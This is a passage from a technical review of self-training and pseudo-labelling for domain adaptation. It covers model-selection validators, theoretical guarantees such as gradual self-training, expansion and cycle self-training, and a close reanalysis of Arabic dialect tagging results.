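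Suppose one spam filter gives every message a 0.99 probability of being legitimate. Its average entropy is 0.06 and its IM score is 0. Another filter labels half the messages spam and half legitimate, always with a confidence of 0.90. Its average entropy is 0.33 and its IM score is 0.37. Choosing the filter with the lowest entropy would select the first, while choosing the one with the highest IM score would select the second. However, the second filter would have the same IM score if all its labels were reversed.

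Deep embedded validation (DEV) weights the losses on source validation data, giving more weight to examples that resemble the target. *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* explains that this correction is needed because the loss on source data is an inconsistent guide to the loss on the target. DEV cannot help much with a dialect word that has no counterpart in the source data, because there is no similar example to weight more heavily.

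Musgrave and colleagues tested validators on 11 image tasks in 2021. They first discarded models whose source accuracy had fallen by more than 2% relative to the unadapted model. The models selected using IM then averaged 68.7% accuracy and those selected using DEV averaged 67.5%, compared with 82.6% for the best models available. Using another validator, which measures how closely the target examples cluster together, led to a model at chance level on every task. The unadapted models averaged 71.5% on a separate set of target images, so a team using IM or DEV might have done better without adaptation.

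Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2022) got better results in a larger study, *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*. They saved a million versions of image models from ten adaptation methods and paired each method with the validator that ranked its models best. The models chosen this way were on average 1.7 to 6.3 points less accurate than those chosen with target labels.

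ATDOC, the only pseudo-labelling method in the study, had the smallest loss, at 1.7 points. Its validator, BNM, gives high scores to predictions that are confident and varied. ATDOC beat the unadapted model on all 31 tasks when target labels were used to choose the models, but did worse than the unadapted model on seven of them when BNM was used instead. Even this result is somewhat optimistic, because Musgrave and colleagues needed target labels to find out that BNM suited ATDOC.

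Source validation accuracy was the best validator for six of the ten methods, but on one group of 12 tasks it ranked the unadapted model first. For one of the six methods, choosing that model missed an average gain of about 7 points on those tasks, though this is still safer than choosing a collapsed model.

Validators can work better than this. In *SALUDA* (2023), which adapts models that interpret laser scans of roads, source validation, entropy and IM all selected usable models, and entropy and IM selected the better ones. *Learning from imperfect quantum data via unsupervised domain adaptation with classical shadows* (2026) uses IM and a second validator, which averages all the candidate models' predictions and picks the model closest to that average. Like agreement between taggers, the second validator fails when the candidates share an error.

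*Selective Prediction Forgetting for Adaptation of Weakly Supervised Localization of Histology Images* (2026) describes model selection as an unresolved issue and chooses its own settings on separate labelled data. It also mentions a recent study that labelled 300 target examples by hand for model selection. *Tune it the Right Way* (2021) considers a small set of target labels reasonable for methods that no label-free validator can tune.

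Musgrave and colleagues and *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* both object that a team with target labels would do better to train on them. The Arabic part-of-speech tagging results support this, since training on a small set of labelled dialect tweets raised accuracy far more than self-training did.

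## Judging in advance whether self-training can correct the errors

Validators compare models that a team has already trained. Several theoretical papers from 2020 and 2021 give conditions under which training on pseudo-labels must reduce errors, or at least limit how fast they grow. A team can compare those conditions with its own data before training anything. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so self-training may still work when they are not met. Most of the proofs cover very simple models, and most of the experiments used image networks that are small and old by the standards of 2026.

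### Many small shifts instead of one large one

A source model that still labels most examples correctly after a small shift may mislabel most of them after a large one. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, therefore studied gradual self-training, which uses unlabelled data from stages between the source and the target. The source model labels the first stage. A new model trains on those labels and labels the second stage, and the process repeats up to the target.

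Their main theorem is about linear classifiers with two classes. It assumes that at every stage some linear classifier separates nearly all the examples and leaves a margin, a strip on either side of the boundary that is almost empty. It also assumes that examples move by less than the width of that strip from one stage to the next, and that the share of each class stays the same. One step of self-training then obeys this bound:

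new loss ≤ 2 / (1 − s) × old loss + lowest possible loss + sampling error

Here s is the size of the shift as a fraction of the margin. The loss is 1 for an example on the wrong side of the boundary, 0 for one on the right side and outside the strip, and between 0 and 1 for one on the right side but inside the strip. The sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of unlabelled examples in the stage.

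Suppose the shift is half the margin and the old loss is 1%. An example that ends up on the wrong side was at most half a margin inside the right side before, so its old loss was at least 0.5. Since the average loss was 1%, at most 2% of examples can have had a loss that high, so at most 2% of the pseudo-labels are wrong. Each wrong pseudo-label can count twice, because it makes the best classifier look worse during training and can hide an error in the classifier that training chooses. The new loss is therefore at most 4%, plus the other two terms. Two more steps of the same size raise the limit to 16% and then 64%.

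Kumar and colleagues constructed a case in which the loss grows exponentially, as the bound allows, doubling every two steps even with unlimited unlabelled data. By their formula, a model that starts with a loss of 1% can have a loss of at least 32% after 12 steps and 50% after 14. If the classes are fully separable and data is unlimited, a model that starts with no loss stays at zero, because zero multiplied by any factor is still zero.

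In another construction, a model that is perfect on the source gets every example wrong after only two small shifts. Self-training directly on the target cannot help in this case, because all the pseudo-labels are wrong.

They then compared the two approaches on three datasets. The first consisted of synthetic clusters that moved over time. The second had handwritten digits, rotated by up to 5 degrees in the source and by 55 to 60 degrees in the target. The third had photographs of high school students, which the model classified by gender. The source photographs were from 1905 to 1935 and the target photographs from 1969 to 1973. The table shows accuracy on the target.

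| Training | Clusters | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source labels only | 47.7 | 31.9 | 75.3 |
| Self-training on the target | 49.6 | 33.0 | 76.9 |
| Self-training on all unlabelled data at once | 92.5 | 38.0 | 78.9 |
| Gradual self-training | 98.8 | 87.9 | 83.8 |

For the photographs, self-training on the target used 2,000 unlabelled images, while gradual self-training used 16,000. The extra data does not explain the whole difference in accuracy, because self-training on all 16,000 at once gained 3.6 points and the gradual version gained 8.5.

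Gradual self-training also needed regularisation. A model already fits its own pseudo-labels perfectly, so without it, retraining on those labels can leave the model's decision boundary unchanged. When Kumar and colleagues turned off two common forms of regularisation, accuracy on the digits fell from 83.8% to 45.8%. More data did not make up for this. In a variant of the digits experiment, the model without regularisation was about 55% accurate with 2,000 images per stage and also with 20,000, while the regularised model stayed above 87%.

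The kind of intermediate data matters too. In one version of the digits experiment, each stage contained a larger share of fully rotated images than the last, but no images rotated by angles in between. Gradual self-training reached 33.5%, about the same as the direct jump. Similarly, to move gradually to dialect, a team needs comments that are themselves partly dialectal, such as a standard sentence with one or two dialect words, rather than a growing share of heavily dialectal comments in a pool of standard ones. The tweets that Khalifa and colleagues filtered out of their test sets may be partly dialectal in this way.

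Some changes in language have no intermediate stage. For example, the same Arabic spelling can mean "prophet" or "we want", with no meaning in between.

He, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Gradual Domain Adaptation*, proved a bound in which errors add up instead of multiplying:

target loss ≤ source loss + a constant × (TΔ + T/√n) + smaller terms

T is the number of steps and Δ is the average distance between neighbouring stages, measured over both inputs and labels, so TΔ is the length of the whole path. The bound doesn't contradict the case of exponential growth, because the terms added at each step can be as large as the growth in that case. The bound can't show that gradual self-training beats leaving the model alone. A lemma in the same paper limits the unadapted model's target loss to its source loss plus a constant times the direct distance from source to target, and that distance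 is never longer than the path.

It is more useful for choosing the number of stages. Each extra stage adds sampling error, so a team gains little by dividing a small pool of comments into dozens of stages. If there are no intermediate data, He and colleagues suggest generating some. They convert source and target examples into lists of numbers inside the network, match them up, and take points on the line between each pair. For text, this would produce internal representations rather than sentences people could check.

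### When a model drops a misleading clue

Suppose nearly all messages with attachments in the lawyer's mailbox are legitimate, while in the nurse's mailbox attachments are equally common in spam and legitimate mail. A spam filter that relied on attachments in the lawyer's mailbox will make errors in the nurse's. *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2020) showed that self-training on unlabelled mail can sometimes stop a filter from relying on such a clue.

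The analysis assumes a linear model and two equally common classes. The model's score is the sum of contributions from a genuine signal and the misleading clue, and the sign of the score determines the predicted label. In the target data, the clue is random noise, unrelated to the label or the signal. The model updates its pseudo-labels after every training step. The overall size of its weights is fixed, so it cannot lower the loss simply by making every score larger.

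For a pseudo-label that the model has just produced, the loss in their analysis is e^(−|score|), which is small when the score is far from zero in either direction. Suppose the clue adds 1 to the score half the time and subtracts 1 the other half:

| Contribution of the signal | Average loss with the clue | Average loss without the clue |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| 0 | 0.37 | 1.00 |

If the signal is strong, the clue raises the average loss, so training reduces its weight. If there is no signal, the clue moves every score away from zero and lowers the loss, so training increases its weight. In this example, the two effects balance when the signal contributes about 0.75. Across a whole dataset, whether the clue's weight falls or grows depends on how many examples have a strong signal.

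The theorem therefore requires that the starting model does well on the target and relies only a little on the clue, and that the signal forms well-separated clusters with gradual edges. Under these conditions, the weight on the clue shrinks towards zero. An accurate starting model can still come to rely more on the clue if it already classifies most examples correctly with extreme confidence. Those examples then have almost no effect on training, and a small group of uncertain examples can increase the weight on the clue.

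For the simplest version of the setting, Chen and colleagues give a formula for how accurate the starting model must be on the target. The formula requires an error rate below about 0.8%, whatever the values of its constants. Hardly any model with a serious shift problem would meet this requirement, but in the paper's experiments self-training succeeded with much less accurate starting models.

In those experiments, each handwritten digit usually had its own colour in the source, while colours were random in the target. When the colour matched the digit 95% of the time in the source, the starting model was 82% accurate on the target, and self-training raised that to 91%. When the match rose to 97%, self-training lowered accuracy from 72% to 67%. In a test on photographs of faces, hair colour perfectly predicted gender in the source but not in the target. Self-training raised accuracy from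 81% to 88%, mostly by correcting errors caused by hair colour. For the digits, the starting accuracy above which self-training helped was somewhere between 72% and 82%, but nothing suggests that the threshold would be the same for text.

The theorem has no confidence filter, and adding one can break its assumptions. In the example with a strong signal, the score has magnitude 3 when the clue agrees with the signal and 1 when it disagrees, giving confidences of 0.95 and 0.73. A threshold of 0.90 keeps only the messages in which they agree. In those messages, attachments predict the label perfectly, in the same direction the old model learned, so nothing in them would train the new model to stop using attachments.

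The result also doesn't cover clues whose meaning reverses instead of becoming random noise. If the spelling of "prophet" nearly always means "we want" in dialect, it is a good clue that the word is *not* part of a name, and the model has to learn the opposite of its old rule.

### When neighbours outvote a wrong label

The invented example of 100 comments containing "we want" showed that correct labels on similar comments can outweigh wrong ones. *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2020) turns this idea into a theorem that also applies to neural networks with many classes.

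Two examples are neighbours here if small changes could turn both into the same input. For text, neighbours might be two comments that differ only in the spelling of a word. Training also penalises the model if a small change to an input changes its prediction, so the model has to fit the pseudo-labels while giving neighbours the same label.

The drawing shows two sets of 12 examples, all with the same true label. R marks a right pseudo-label, W marks a wrong one, and lines connect neighbours.

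```
Scattered errors              Clustered errors

  R       R       R           R - R - R
  |       |       |           |   |   |
R-W-R   R-W-R   R-W-R         R - R - R     W - W - W
                              |   |   |
                              R - R - R
```

Both sets have nine right pseudo-labels and three wrong ones. On the left, each mislabelled example has three correctly labelled neighbours. A model that must give all four the same label can overturn either the one wrong pseudo-label or the three right ones. Overturning the wrong one fits the pseudo-labels better, so the model corrects all three errors. On the right, the mislabelled examples are connected only to one another. The model can fit every pseudo-label and still give neighbours the same label, so it keeps all three errors. Accuracy starts at 75% in both sets, then rises to 100% on the left and stays at 75% on the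 right.

Wei and colleagues measure this property with an expansion factor, c. A group of examples has an expansion factor of 4 if the group and its neighbours together are four times as large as the group alone. This is true of the wrong examples on the left, while those on the right have a factor of 1. The theorem assumes that fewer than a third of the pseudo-labels are wrong in *every* class, and that all groups up to the size of the wrong set in the worst class have a factor above 3. (A relaxed version needs expansion only for groups of wrong examples.) The error rate after training is then limited by

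new error ≤ 2 / (c − 1) × old error + 2c / (c − 1) × μ

where μ is the share of examples that a small change could push into another class. With c = 5, the new error is at most half the old one, plus 2.5μ. The value of c in the formula also cannot exceed 1 divided by the error rate in the worst class. If a quarter of the labels in that class are wrong, c is at most 4, and the theorem guarantees a reduction of no more than a third.

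The proof works by counting where the new model's labels differ from the pseudo-labels. Suppose the model kept many of the wrong pseudo-labels. It would have to give the same wrong labels to most neighbours of those examples, and expansion ensures that the neighbours with correct pseudo-labels outnumber the errors it kept. Its labels would then differ from the pseudo-labels on more examples than the true labels do, so training would not produce it.

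Text can violate these assumptions when a small change alters the correct label. "Jordan scored" and "Jordan voted" differ by one word, but the first probably refers to a person and the second may refer to a country. If a team treats such sentences as neighbours, wrong labels can spread between classes. Dialect words that all resemble the same standard word may also form a cluster like the one on the right. Even if a cluster is weakly connected to correctly labelled examples, that may not be enough to correct its errors. If 30 wrong examples have a single link to the rest, the model may fit the pseudo-labels and be inconsistent only across that link.

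The Arabic name tagger also fails the condition on starting accuracy. On the dialect development tweets, it got 37% of the tokens in people's names wrong and more than 90% of those in organisations' names. It still gained up to 10 F1 points from self-training on dialect, so a model can improve without meeting the condition. For organisations, though, there were very few correct labels to offset the wrong ones.

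A team can't calculate the expansion factor from its own data, because the expansion assumption concerns all the inputs that could occur, and even a large sample usually contains few pairs close enough to count as neighbours. Wei and colleagues illustrated the assumption with a program that generates images, because they could search its whole range of outputs for neighbours. The basic self-training loop has no penalty for inconsistent predictions, so the theorem does not directly apply to it. Hiding or replacing words during training would bring the loop closer to the conditions the theorem assumes.

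### When a wrong rule fits all the labels

Liu and colleagues, who measured how shift skews the mix of pseudo-labels, also constructed a case in which standard self-training can settle on a wrong rule. Each input consists of three numbers, x₁, x₂ and x₃, each −1, 0 or 1. The correct label is x₁² − x₂². In the source, x₃ is always x₂ or −x₂, so x₁² − x₃² also gives the correct label. In the target, x₃ is always x₁ or −x₁, so that rule always gives 0.

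| x₁² | x₂² | Correct label | Share of source | Share of target | Wrong rule on source | Wrong rule on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 81% | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 9% | 25% | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 9% | 25% | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1% | 25% | 0 | 0 |

The wrong rule makes no errors on the source and gets half the target wrong. A model that has learned this rule labels every target example 0, then trains on those labels. The rule fits all the source labels and pseudo-labels, so the loss is already zero and training doesn't change the model. Standard self-training ends up with a random one of the rules that fit the source. With three numbers in the input, there are two such rules, so it fails half the time. With 101 numbers built in the same way, there are 100 such rules and only one works on the target, so it fails 99% of the time.

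Liu and colleagues proposed cycle self-training as a remedy. It adds a check in the opposite direction: a classifier trained only on the target pseudo-labels should also work on the source, where the true labels are known. The network has one shared part, which turns inputs into features, and two small classifiers on top of it. Each cycle has three steps:

1. The source classifier labels the target data.
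2. The target classifier trains on these pseudo-labels.
3. The shared features change so that both classifiers do better on the labelled source data.

In the example, the wrong rule produces only zeros as pseudo-labels. The simplest target classifier that fits them always predicts 0, which is wrong for 18% of the source data. The correct rule produces correct pseudo-labels, and a target classifier trained on them makes no errors on the source data. The check therefore favours the correct rule, and Liu and colleagues proved that their method finds it in this setting with high probability, given enough target data.

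They also proved a more general bound for data with an expansion property similar to the one above, the same class shares in source and target, and no overlap between classes. The source classifier's error on the target is at most the sum of

- the target classifier's error on the source
- the share of target examples on which the two classifiers disagree
- terms that depend on expansion and on how often small changes to an input alter the target classifier's prediction.

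A team can measure the first two quantities without target labels. If they are 5% and 3%, the target error is at most 8% plus the remaining terms. Those terms could be large, and the team can't fully calculate them because it doesn't know the expansion of its data.

The full method also changes how training rewards confidence. The usual approach of minimising ordinary entropy can push a wrong prediction so close to certainty that later rounds cannot correct it. Liu and colleagues use Tsallis entropy, a family of measures that includes ordinary entropy and gentler alternatives. With two classes and a confidence of 0.99, the gentlest version they allow pushes the model towards certainty less than half as hard as ordinary entropy does.

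The image experiments by Liu and colleagues do not show that the reverse check is enough by itself. In the conference version of their paper, a standard self-training method reached 74.5% on VisDA-2017, averaged over the classes. The full cycle method reached 79.9%, but only 72.0% without Tsallis entropy. An earlier version of the paper used overall accuracy, and there the cycle method without Tsallis entropy did better than the standard method, 70.1% against 64.9%. Combining the check with Tsallis entropy gave the best result in both versions, but whether the check alone beat standard self-training depended on which accuracy measure they used.

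Like reverse validation, the check can miss errors that don't lower accuracy on the source. It can also penalise correct labels if the meaning of the labels has changed. Suppose the new user considers the wine newsletter spam and the model labels it correctly. A classifier trained on that label would misclassify the lawyer's mail, and cycle self-training would push the model back towards the old label.

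### Questions to ask about a shift

A team needs labels to check whether the starting model is right on most examples of each kind. It should check each class separately, because overall accuracy can be high even when most predictions in one class are wrong. If 12 of 60 randomly chosen examples from a class are wrong, the true error rate is probably between 10% and 30%, which is just low enough for the expansion theorem. The team should also check groups that cut across the classes, such as comments close to standard Arabic and heavily dialectal comments. Unlabelled data can sometimes show that the starting model is too inaccurate, because the predicted class shares may be impossible to reconcile with what the team knows about the target, but they can't confirm that it is accurate enough. More unlabelled data also can't make up for a poor starting model. Amini and colleagues describe a result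 in which self-training gets as close as desired to the best possible classifier given enough unlabelled examples, but only if the initial error rate is below a fixed constant.

To look for intermediate data without any labels, a team can train a classifier to distinguish source text from target text, rank the unlabelled comments by its score, and read some from the middle to see if they mix the two varieties. The reading is necessary because very short comments can also get middling scores. It is harder to tell whether the steps are small enough. He and colleagues note that the distance in their bound depends on labels as well as inputs, and they can estimate it from unlabelled data only by assuming that the relation between features and labels stays the same. With a small labelled sample from the first stage, the team could check directly whether most of that stage's pseudo-labels are right.

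A team can partly check without labels whether errors are scattered or systematic by making small changes that should not affect the label, such as replacing one city with another, and counting how often the prediction changes. If it changes often, similar examples are getting conflicting labels, and the correct labels may outweigh the wrong ones in self-training. If it rarely changes, the model is either consistently right or consistently wrong, and a person has to decide which. For example, a speaker of the dialect could read a list of the words that the tagger most often marks as names and immediately notice that "we want" is on it, an error that affects hundreds of comments.

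The team cannot tell from unlabelled text whether the correct label for the same input has changed, so it has to ask the new users, compare the instructions given to annotators, or label some examples itself. Gradual self-training can follow a boundary that moves slowly along with the data, but it cannot detect a change in the labels themselves.

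## What self-training recovered on Arabic dialects

The Arabic taggers don't meet several of these theoretical conditions. Their training goes straight from standard Arabic to dialect, and the name tagger initially gets most organisations wrong. Self-training still improved both taggers, though it recovered far more for names than for parts of speech.

### Finding names

Khalifa and colleagues self-trained their base model on the pool of 27,000 dialect comments with six selection settings, and their large model with one. The table shows F1 on the two sets of test tweets. The last column is the gain on dialect tweets divided by the gap between standard and dialect tweets, which was 20.35 points for the base model and 20.97 for the large one.

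| Model | Selection | Standard | Dialect | Gain on dialect | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Unadapted | 60.42 or 61.88 | 40.07 | | |
| | S = 50 | 60.98 | 43.88 | 3.81 | 19% |
| | S = 100 | 61.13 | 42.01 | 1.94 | 10% |
| | S = 200 | 61.46 | 43.49 | 3.42 | 17% |
| | τ = 0.80 | 63.36 | 46.97 | 6.90 | 34% |
| | τ = 0.90 | 61.02 | 50.10 | 10.03 | 49% |
| | τ = 0.95 | 62.25 | 47.91 | 7.84 | 39% |
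| Large | Unadapted | 68.32 | 47.35 | | |
| | τ = 0.90 | 67.21 | 55.42 | 8.07 | 38% |

Every self-training setting helped on dialect, and every threshold did better than every fixed size. The best setting recovered about half of the gap between the two kinds of tweets, but only 21% of the 47.68-point gap between newspaper text and dialect tweets.

After self-training, the base model did better on dialect than the unadapted large model. The self-trained large model beat the unadapted base model by 15.35 points, which Khalifa and colleagues call remarkable. But 7.28 of those points come from using a larger model, and the other 8.07 come from self-training.

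The base model has two published baselines on standard Arabic, 60.42 and 61.88. All six self-training settings scored above the first, but four scored below the second, so whether self-training lowered the model's score depends on which baseline is right. The large model has only one published baseline, and self-training lowered its score by 1.11 points.

### Tagging parts of speech

The gains in part-of-speech accuracy were much smaller. The thresholds also differ from those for names, with 0.85 in place of 0.95.

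| Model | Selection | Egyptian | Gulf | Levantine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Unadapted | 78.38 | 83.72 | 78.17 |
| | S = 50 | 80.79 | 85.13 | 79.91 |
| | S = 100 | 80.43 | 84.74 | 79.16 |
| | S = 200 | 78.75 | 84.21 | 79.40 |
| | τ = 0.90 | 79.52 | 83.97 | 79.21 |
| | τ = 0.85 | 78.97 | 83.53 | 79.06 |
| | τ = 0.80 | 78.88 | 83.72 | 78.50 |
| Large | Unadapted | 82.28 | 85.95 | 81.24 |
| | S = 50 | 82.65 | 87.76 | 83.70 |

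Self-training at its best setting, S = 50, gained 2.41 points on Egyptian, 1.41 on Gulf and 1.74 on Levantine. That is 15%, 17% and 15% of the gain from fine-tuning with dialect labels. Switching to the large model without self-training gained more, at 2.2 to 3.9 points.

Self-training the large model recovered 21% of its headroom on both Gulf and Levantine but only 3% on Egyptian, the dialect on which the base model gained the most. On Gulf, the base model lost 0.19 points with a threshold of 0.85 and gained nothing with 0.80, although Khalifa and colleagues describe the improvements as consistent. Each dialect has at most about 105 test tweets, so these differences are too small to mean much.

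### Possible reasons for the difference

Khalifa and colleagues do not explain why thresholds worked better for names and small fixed sizes worked better for parts of speech. Perhaps a confidently labelled comment is much more likely to be entirely correct when the task is tagging names. The unadapted name tagger labelled about 95% of dialect tokens correctly, mostly because few tokens are names. If errors were independent, it would label every token correctly in about 33% of 20-token comments, while a part-of-speech tagger with 78% accuracy would do so in fewer than 1%.

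A confidence filter should raise both figures, but a rule that accepts many comments would still let in more wrong part-of-speech tags than wrong name labels. The Egyptian results fit this explanation, because accuracy fell with every increase in S and every reduction in τ. The part-of-speech tagger also had only about 245 labelled sentences to counteract the errors, while the name tagger had about 150,000 labelled tokens. Khalifa and colleagues don't report how many comments each threshold selected, so their results can't confirm or rule out this explanation.

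Any method that uses these comments may be unable to recover all of the headroom, because the test tweets contain hashtags, user names and web addresses, which are probably rare in comments on news sites.

Inconsistent labels are another obstacle. In the same collection of dialect tweets, Abo Mokh, Dakota and Kübler (2022), in *Improving POS Tagging for Arabic Dialects on Out-of-Domain Texts*, found that none of the negation markers in the Gulf tweets had the negation tag, and that "three" was tagged as a number in "three minutes" but as a noun in "three years". A model can learn some of these labelling habits from labelled dialect text, but not from unlabelled comments. When Abo Mokh and colleagues made the training labels more consistent, a different tagger's accuracy on travel phrases rose by 12 to 23 points. They also merged some tags, which may account for some of the increase by making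 the task easier.

### Which errors disappeared

Khalifa and colleagues compared the base name tagger's errors on the dialect development tweets before and after self-training with τ = 0.90. After self-training, the tagger marked 64 ordinary tokens as names, down from 159, and missed 168 name tokens, up from 162.

The rise in missed names is doubtful, because the "after" count includes 16 more organisation tokens than the "before" count. Missed tokens in the names of people and places fell from 105 to 102. Missed organisation tokens rose from 57 of 72 to 66 of 88, which is a smaller share. The following percentages come from the published counts, where a token is correct only if the model also chose the right type of name.

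| Type | Precision before | Precision after | Recall before | Recall after | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 44% | 63% | 63% | 64% | 52.0 | 63.8 |
| Places | 61% | 67% | 39% | 40% | 47.8 | 50.4 |
| Organisations | 22% | 73% | 7% | 13% | 10.5 | 21.4 |

Most of the improvement is therefore in precision. A user who wants a list of names would have far fewer false ones to delete, but the list would still lack more than half of the name tokens in the tweets.

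The average F1 in this table rises by 8.4 points, and organisations account for 3.6 of them, even though the model got only six more organisation tokens right. Each type counts equally in the average, so a few tokens of a rare type can change it a lot. The test scores are based on whole names instead of tokens, but they also weight the types equally.

Khalifa and colleagues describe the drop in false names as a regularising effect. The selection rule may have contributed, because it favours comments without names, which would mainly teach the model that dialect words are not names. This could also make the model miss real names. After self-training, it no longer recognised the politician ElBaradei or the actor Vin Diesel in some of the tweets. It recognised the surname el-Ganzouri, which never occurs in the newspaper training data, after the first name Kamal, but missed it in another sentence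 without the first name.

Some clues still misled the model after self-training. In "ya batal" ("hey, hero"), it labelled "batal" as a person because "ya" usually comes before a person's name.

### How much of the gain came from dialect

The name tagger might have improved simply because it trained on more informal text, whether or not the text was in dialect. To test this, Khalifa and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same amount of unlabelled standard Arabic from the same collection of online comments. The table shows F1 on the dialect development tweets.

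| Threshold | Standard comments | Dialect comments | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 43.88 | 44.46 | 0.58 |
| 0.90 | 44.69 | 47.83 | 3.14 |
| 0.95 | 43.43 | 46.87 | 3.44 |
| Average | 44.00 | 46.39 | 2.39 |

The published averages, 43.67 and 46.34, don't match the individual scores, and the 2.67-point gap between them overstates the advantage of dialect comments. Dialect comments still have an advantage in the corrected averages and at every threshold, though it is small at 0.80.

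The paper concludes that the gain comes mainly from the dialect comments, but it doesn't report the unadapted model's score on the development tweets, which is needed to check this. If that score was close to the model's 40.07 on the test tweets, standard comments raised F1 by about 3.9 points and dialect comments by about 6.3. More than 60% of the average gain would then be possible without any dialect text. Standard comments may help because they contain informal writing that newspapers lack, or because extra examples without names make the model less likely to mark words as names.

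The control is also not perfectly matched. The two pools were the same size, but a threshold probably accepts more comments in standard Arabic, where the model is more confident.

### Adding some dialect labels

For part-of-speech tagging, Khalifa and colleagues also added between 0% and 100% of the labelled dialect tweets to the standard training data, and compared results with and without self-training at S = 100. They report that self-training helped at every percentage, and most at 20%, or about 49 labelled tweets per dialect.

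A few labelled tweets may introduce tags that standard news text lacks, and self-training can then spread those tags to similar words in the unlabelled comments. The exact size of the benefit is uncertain because the paper shows these results only as curves and describes them as test accuracy in the text but development accuracy in the caption.

### How far to trust the scores

Khalifa and colleagues report one score per setting, with no repeated training runs or measure of variation. The two baseline scores on standard tweets differ by 1.46 points, which could be due to separate runs or a copying error. The fall in false names from 159 to 64 is too large to be explained by which tweets were sampled. Each part-of-speech gain is much easier to doubt on its own, although S = 50 improved the base model on all three dialects.

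Khalifa and colleagues had a development set of labelled dialect tweets for choosing among settings, and the three thresholds for names ranked in the same order on it as on the test tweets. The choice of τ = 0.90 therefore did not just reflect luck on the test set, but someone without dialect labels would not have known to make it.

A follow-up study from the same year, *Zero-Resource Multi-Dialectal Arabic Natural Language Understanding*, applied self-training to sarcasm detection, with 4,506 tweets in standard Arabic for training and 2,268 in dialect for testing. F1 on dialect rose from 60.17 to 62.66 for the base model and from 62.90 to 67.43 for the large model, recovering 29% and 52% of the gap.

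Both results used S = 100 with equal numbers selected from each class. Without this balancing, the selected tweets came from the more common class, non-sarcastic tweets. Thresholds did so much worse that the study left them out. Three of the six fixed-size settings lowered the base model's score on the test tweets, though two of those three had raised it on the development tweets.

Even with the best setting, self-training reduced the number of development tweets the base model labelled correctly, from 861 to 857 of 1,202. If the smaller class in the published counts is the sarcastic one, the model found 45 more sarcastic tweets but wrongly marked 49 more ordinary ones as sarcastic. F1 still rose because the average gives both classes equal weight. A user who mainly wants to catch sarcasm would prefer the new model, despite its four extra errors.

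### Later work on Arabic dialects

XLM-RoBERTa predates 2021, so these results are weak evidence of how much a current model would gain. The most direct successor is *AdaSL* (2022), which also transfers taggers for names and parts of speech from standard Arabic to dialect. It combines self-training with further pretraining on unlabelled dialect text, a way of merging the representations of word pieces, and training that makes the model represent standard and dialect text more similarly.

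*A Survey on Arabic Named Entity Recognition* (2023) credits AdaSL with the best results on this transfer at the time. In 2026, *Cross-Dialect NER for Bangla Regional Dialects Using Leave-One-Dialect-Out Cross-Validation and Explainable AI* still described AdaSL's results as state of the art. These results are for the whole combination, so they don't show how much self-training contributed.

No newer study appears to have repeated the original comparison with a current model. The labelled dialect text from Jarrar and colleagues would allow a better test of name recognition, because a team could train on some of the dialect labels and measure how much accuracy there is to recover, a measurement the 2021 study lacked.

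*Curriculum Learning and Pseudo-Labeling Improve the Generalization of Multi-Label Arabic Dialect Identification* (2026) used pseudo-labels for another task, identifying all the dialects in which a sentence is acceptable, because existing datasets usually name only one. Classifiers trained for each dialect produced pseudo-labels with a recall of 51.4%, averaged over the dialects. Prompting GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, raised recall to 66.3%. Prompting a stronger model may therefore produce better pseudo-labels than using a small classifier.

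*GigaSpeech 3* (2026) reports the largest recent experiment, which is in speech recognition. Liu, Tu and colleagues had about 60 hours of transcribed speech for each of five dialects, so this is not zero-shot transfer. They trained a recogniser on those hours, then improved it by pretraining on unlabelled speech in the same dialect and fine-tuning it again. They used it to transcribe more speech, filtered the transcripts, and trained a new recogniser from scratch on what was left. The table shows the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words spoken.

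| Dialect | Transcribed speech only | With pretraining on unlabelled speech | New model trained on pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algerian | 53.47 | 38.47 | 33.64 |
| Egyptian | 43.92 | 31.81 | 29.32 |
| Iraqi | 42.50 | 31.35 | 29.99 |
| Saudi | 13.17 | 12.98 | 12.12 |
| Syrian | 58.88 | 15.11 | 14.25 |

In all five dialects, the new models beat the models that had labelled their training data, even though the new models started from random parameters and saw no human transcripts. But in every dialect except Saudi, pretraining on unlabelled speech had already reduced errors by much more than the pseudo-labels did. A team with plenty of unlabelled dialect text should therefore compare self-training with further pretraining on the same text.

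The Saudi and Syrian figures in the last column were measured after four rounds of filtering, retraining and relabelling. The team did not run these rounds on the other three dialects, because the procedure assumes a sufficiently accurate starting model.

An earlier speech study found that the model's own uncertainty could be a poor filter. In *uDistil-Whisper*, Waheed, Kadaoui and colleagues (2024) trained smaller recognisers on transcripts from Whisper, a large multilingual one. For one small model, keeping only the low-entropy transcripts raised the word error rate on Saudi television speech from 78.4% without a filter to 92.0%. But filtering by average confidence reduced the rate on Moroccan speech from 95.1% to 87.8%.

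The two best filters used a second model to check the transcripts. One compared Whisper's transcript with another recogniser's, and the other measured how closely the transcript matched the audio. Self-training with the second filter cut a somewhat larger model's error rate on the Saudi speech from 70.7% to 58.7%. These filters need no labels, but they need another model that already handles the dialect reasonably well.

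## Gains and null results on other text tasks

Results on other text tasks vary even more than those on Arabic. Self-training has raised accuracy by more than 30 points in some tests and left it unchanged or lowered it in others. Almost all the models are relatives of BERT from before 2025, so the sizes of the gains are only of historical interest. But the tests cover enough kinds of shift to suggest when self-training works.

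### Classifiers that had never seen the task

The largest gains come from *Zero-Shot Text Classification with Self-Training* (Gera, Halfon and colleagues, 2022), which started with three models trained on entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Such a model can sort texts into categories it was never trained on. The user pairs a text with "This example is joy", "This example is anger" and so on, and the model picks the category whose sentence follows most strongly from the text. The shift here is in the task, because the models were trained on labels for entailment but not for topics, sentiment or emotions.

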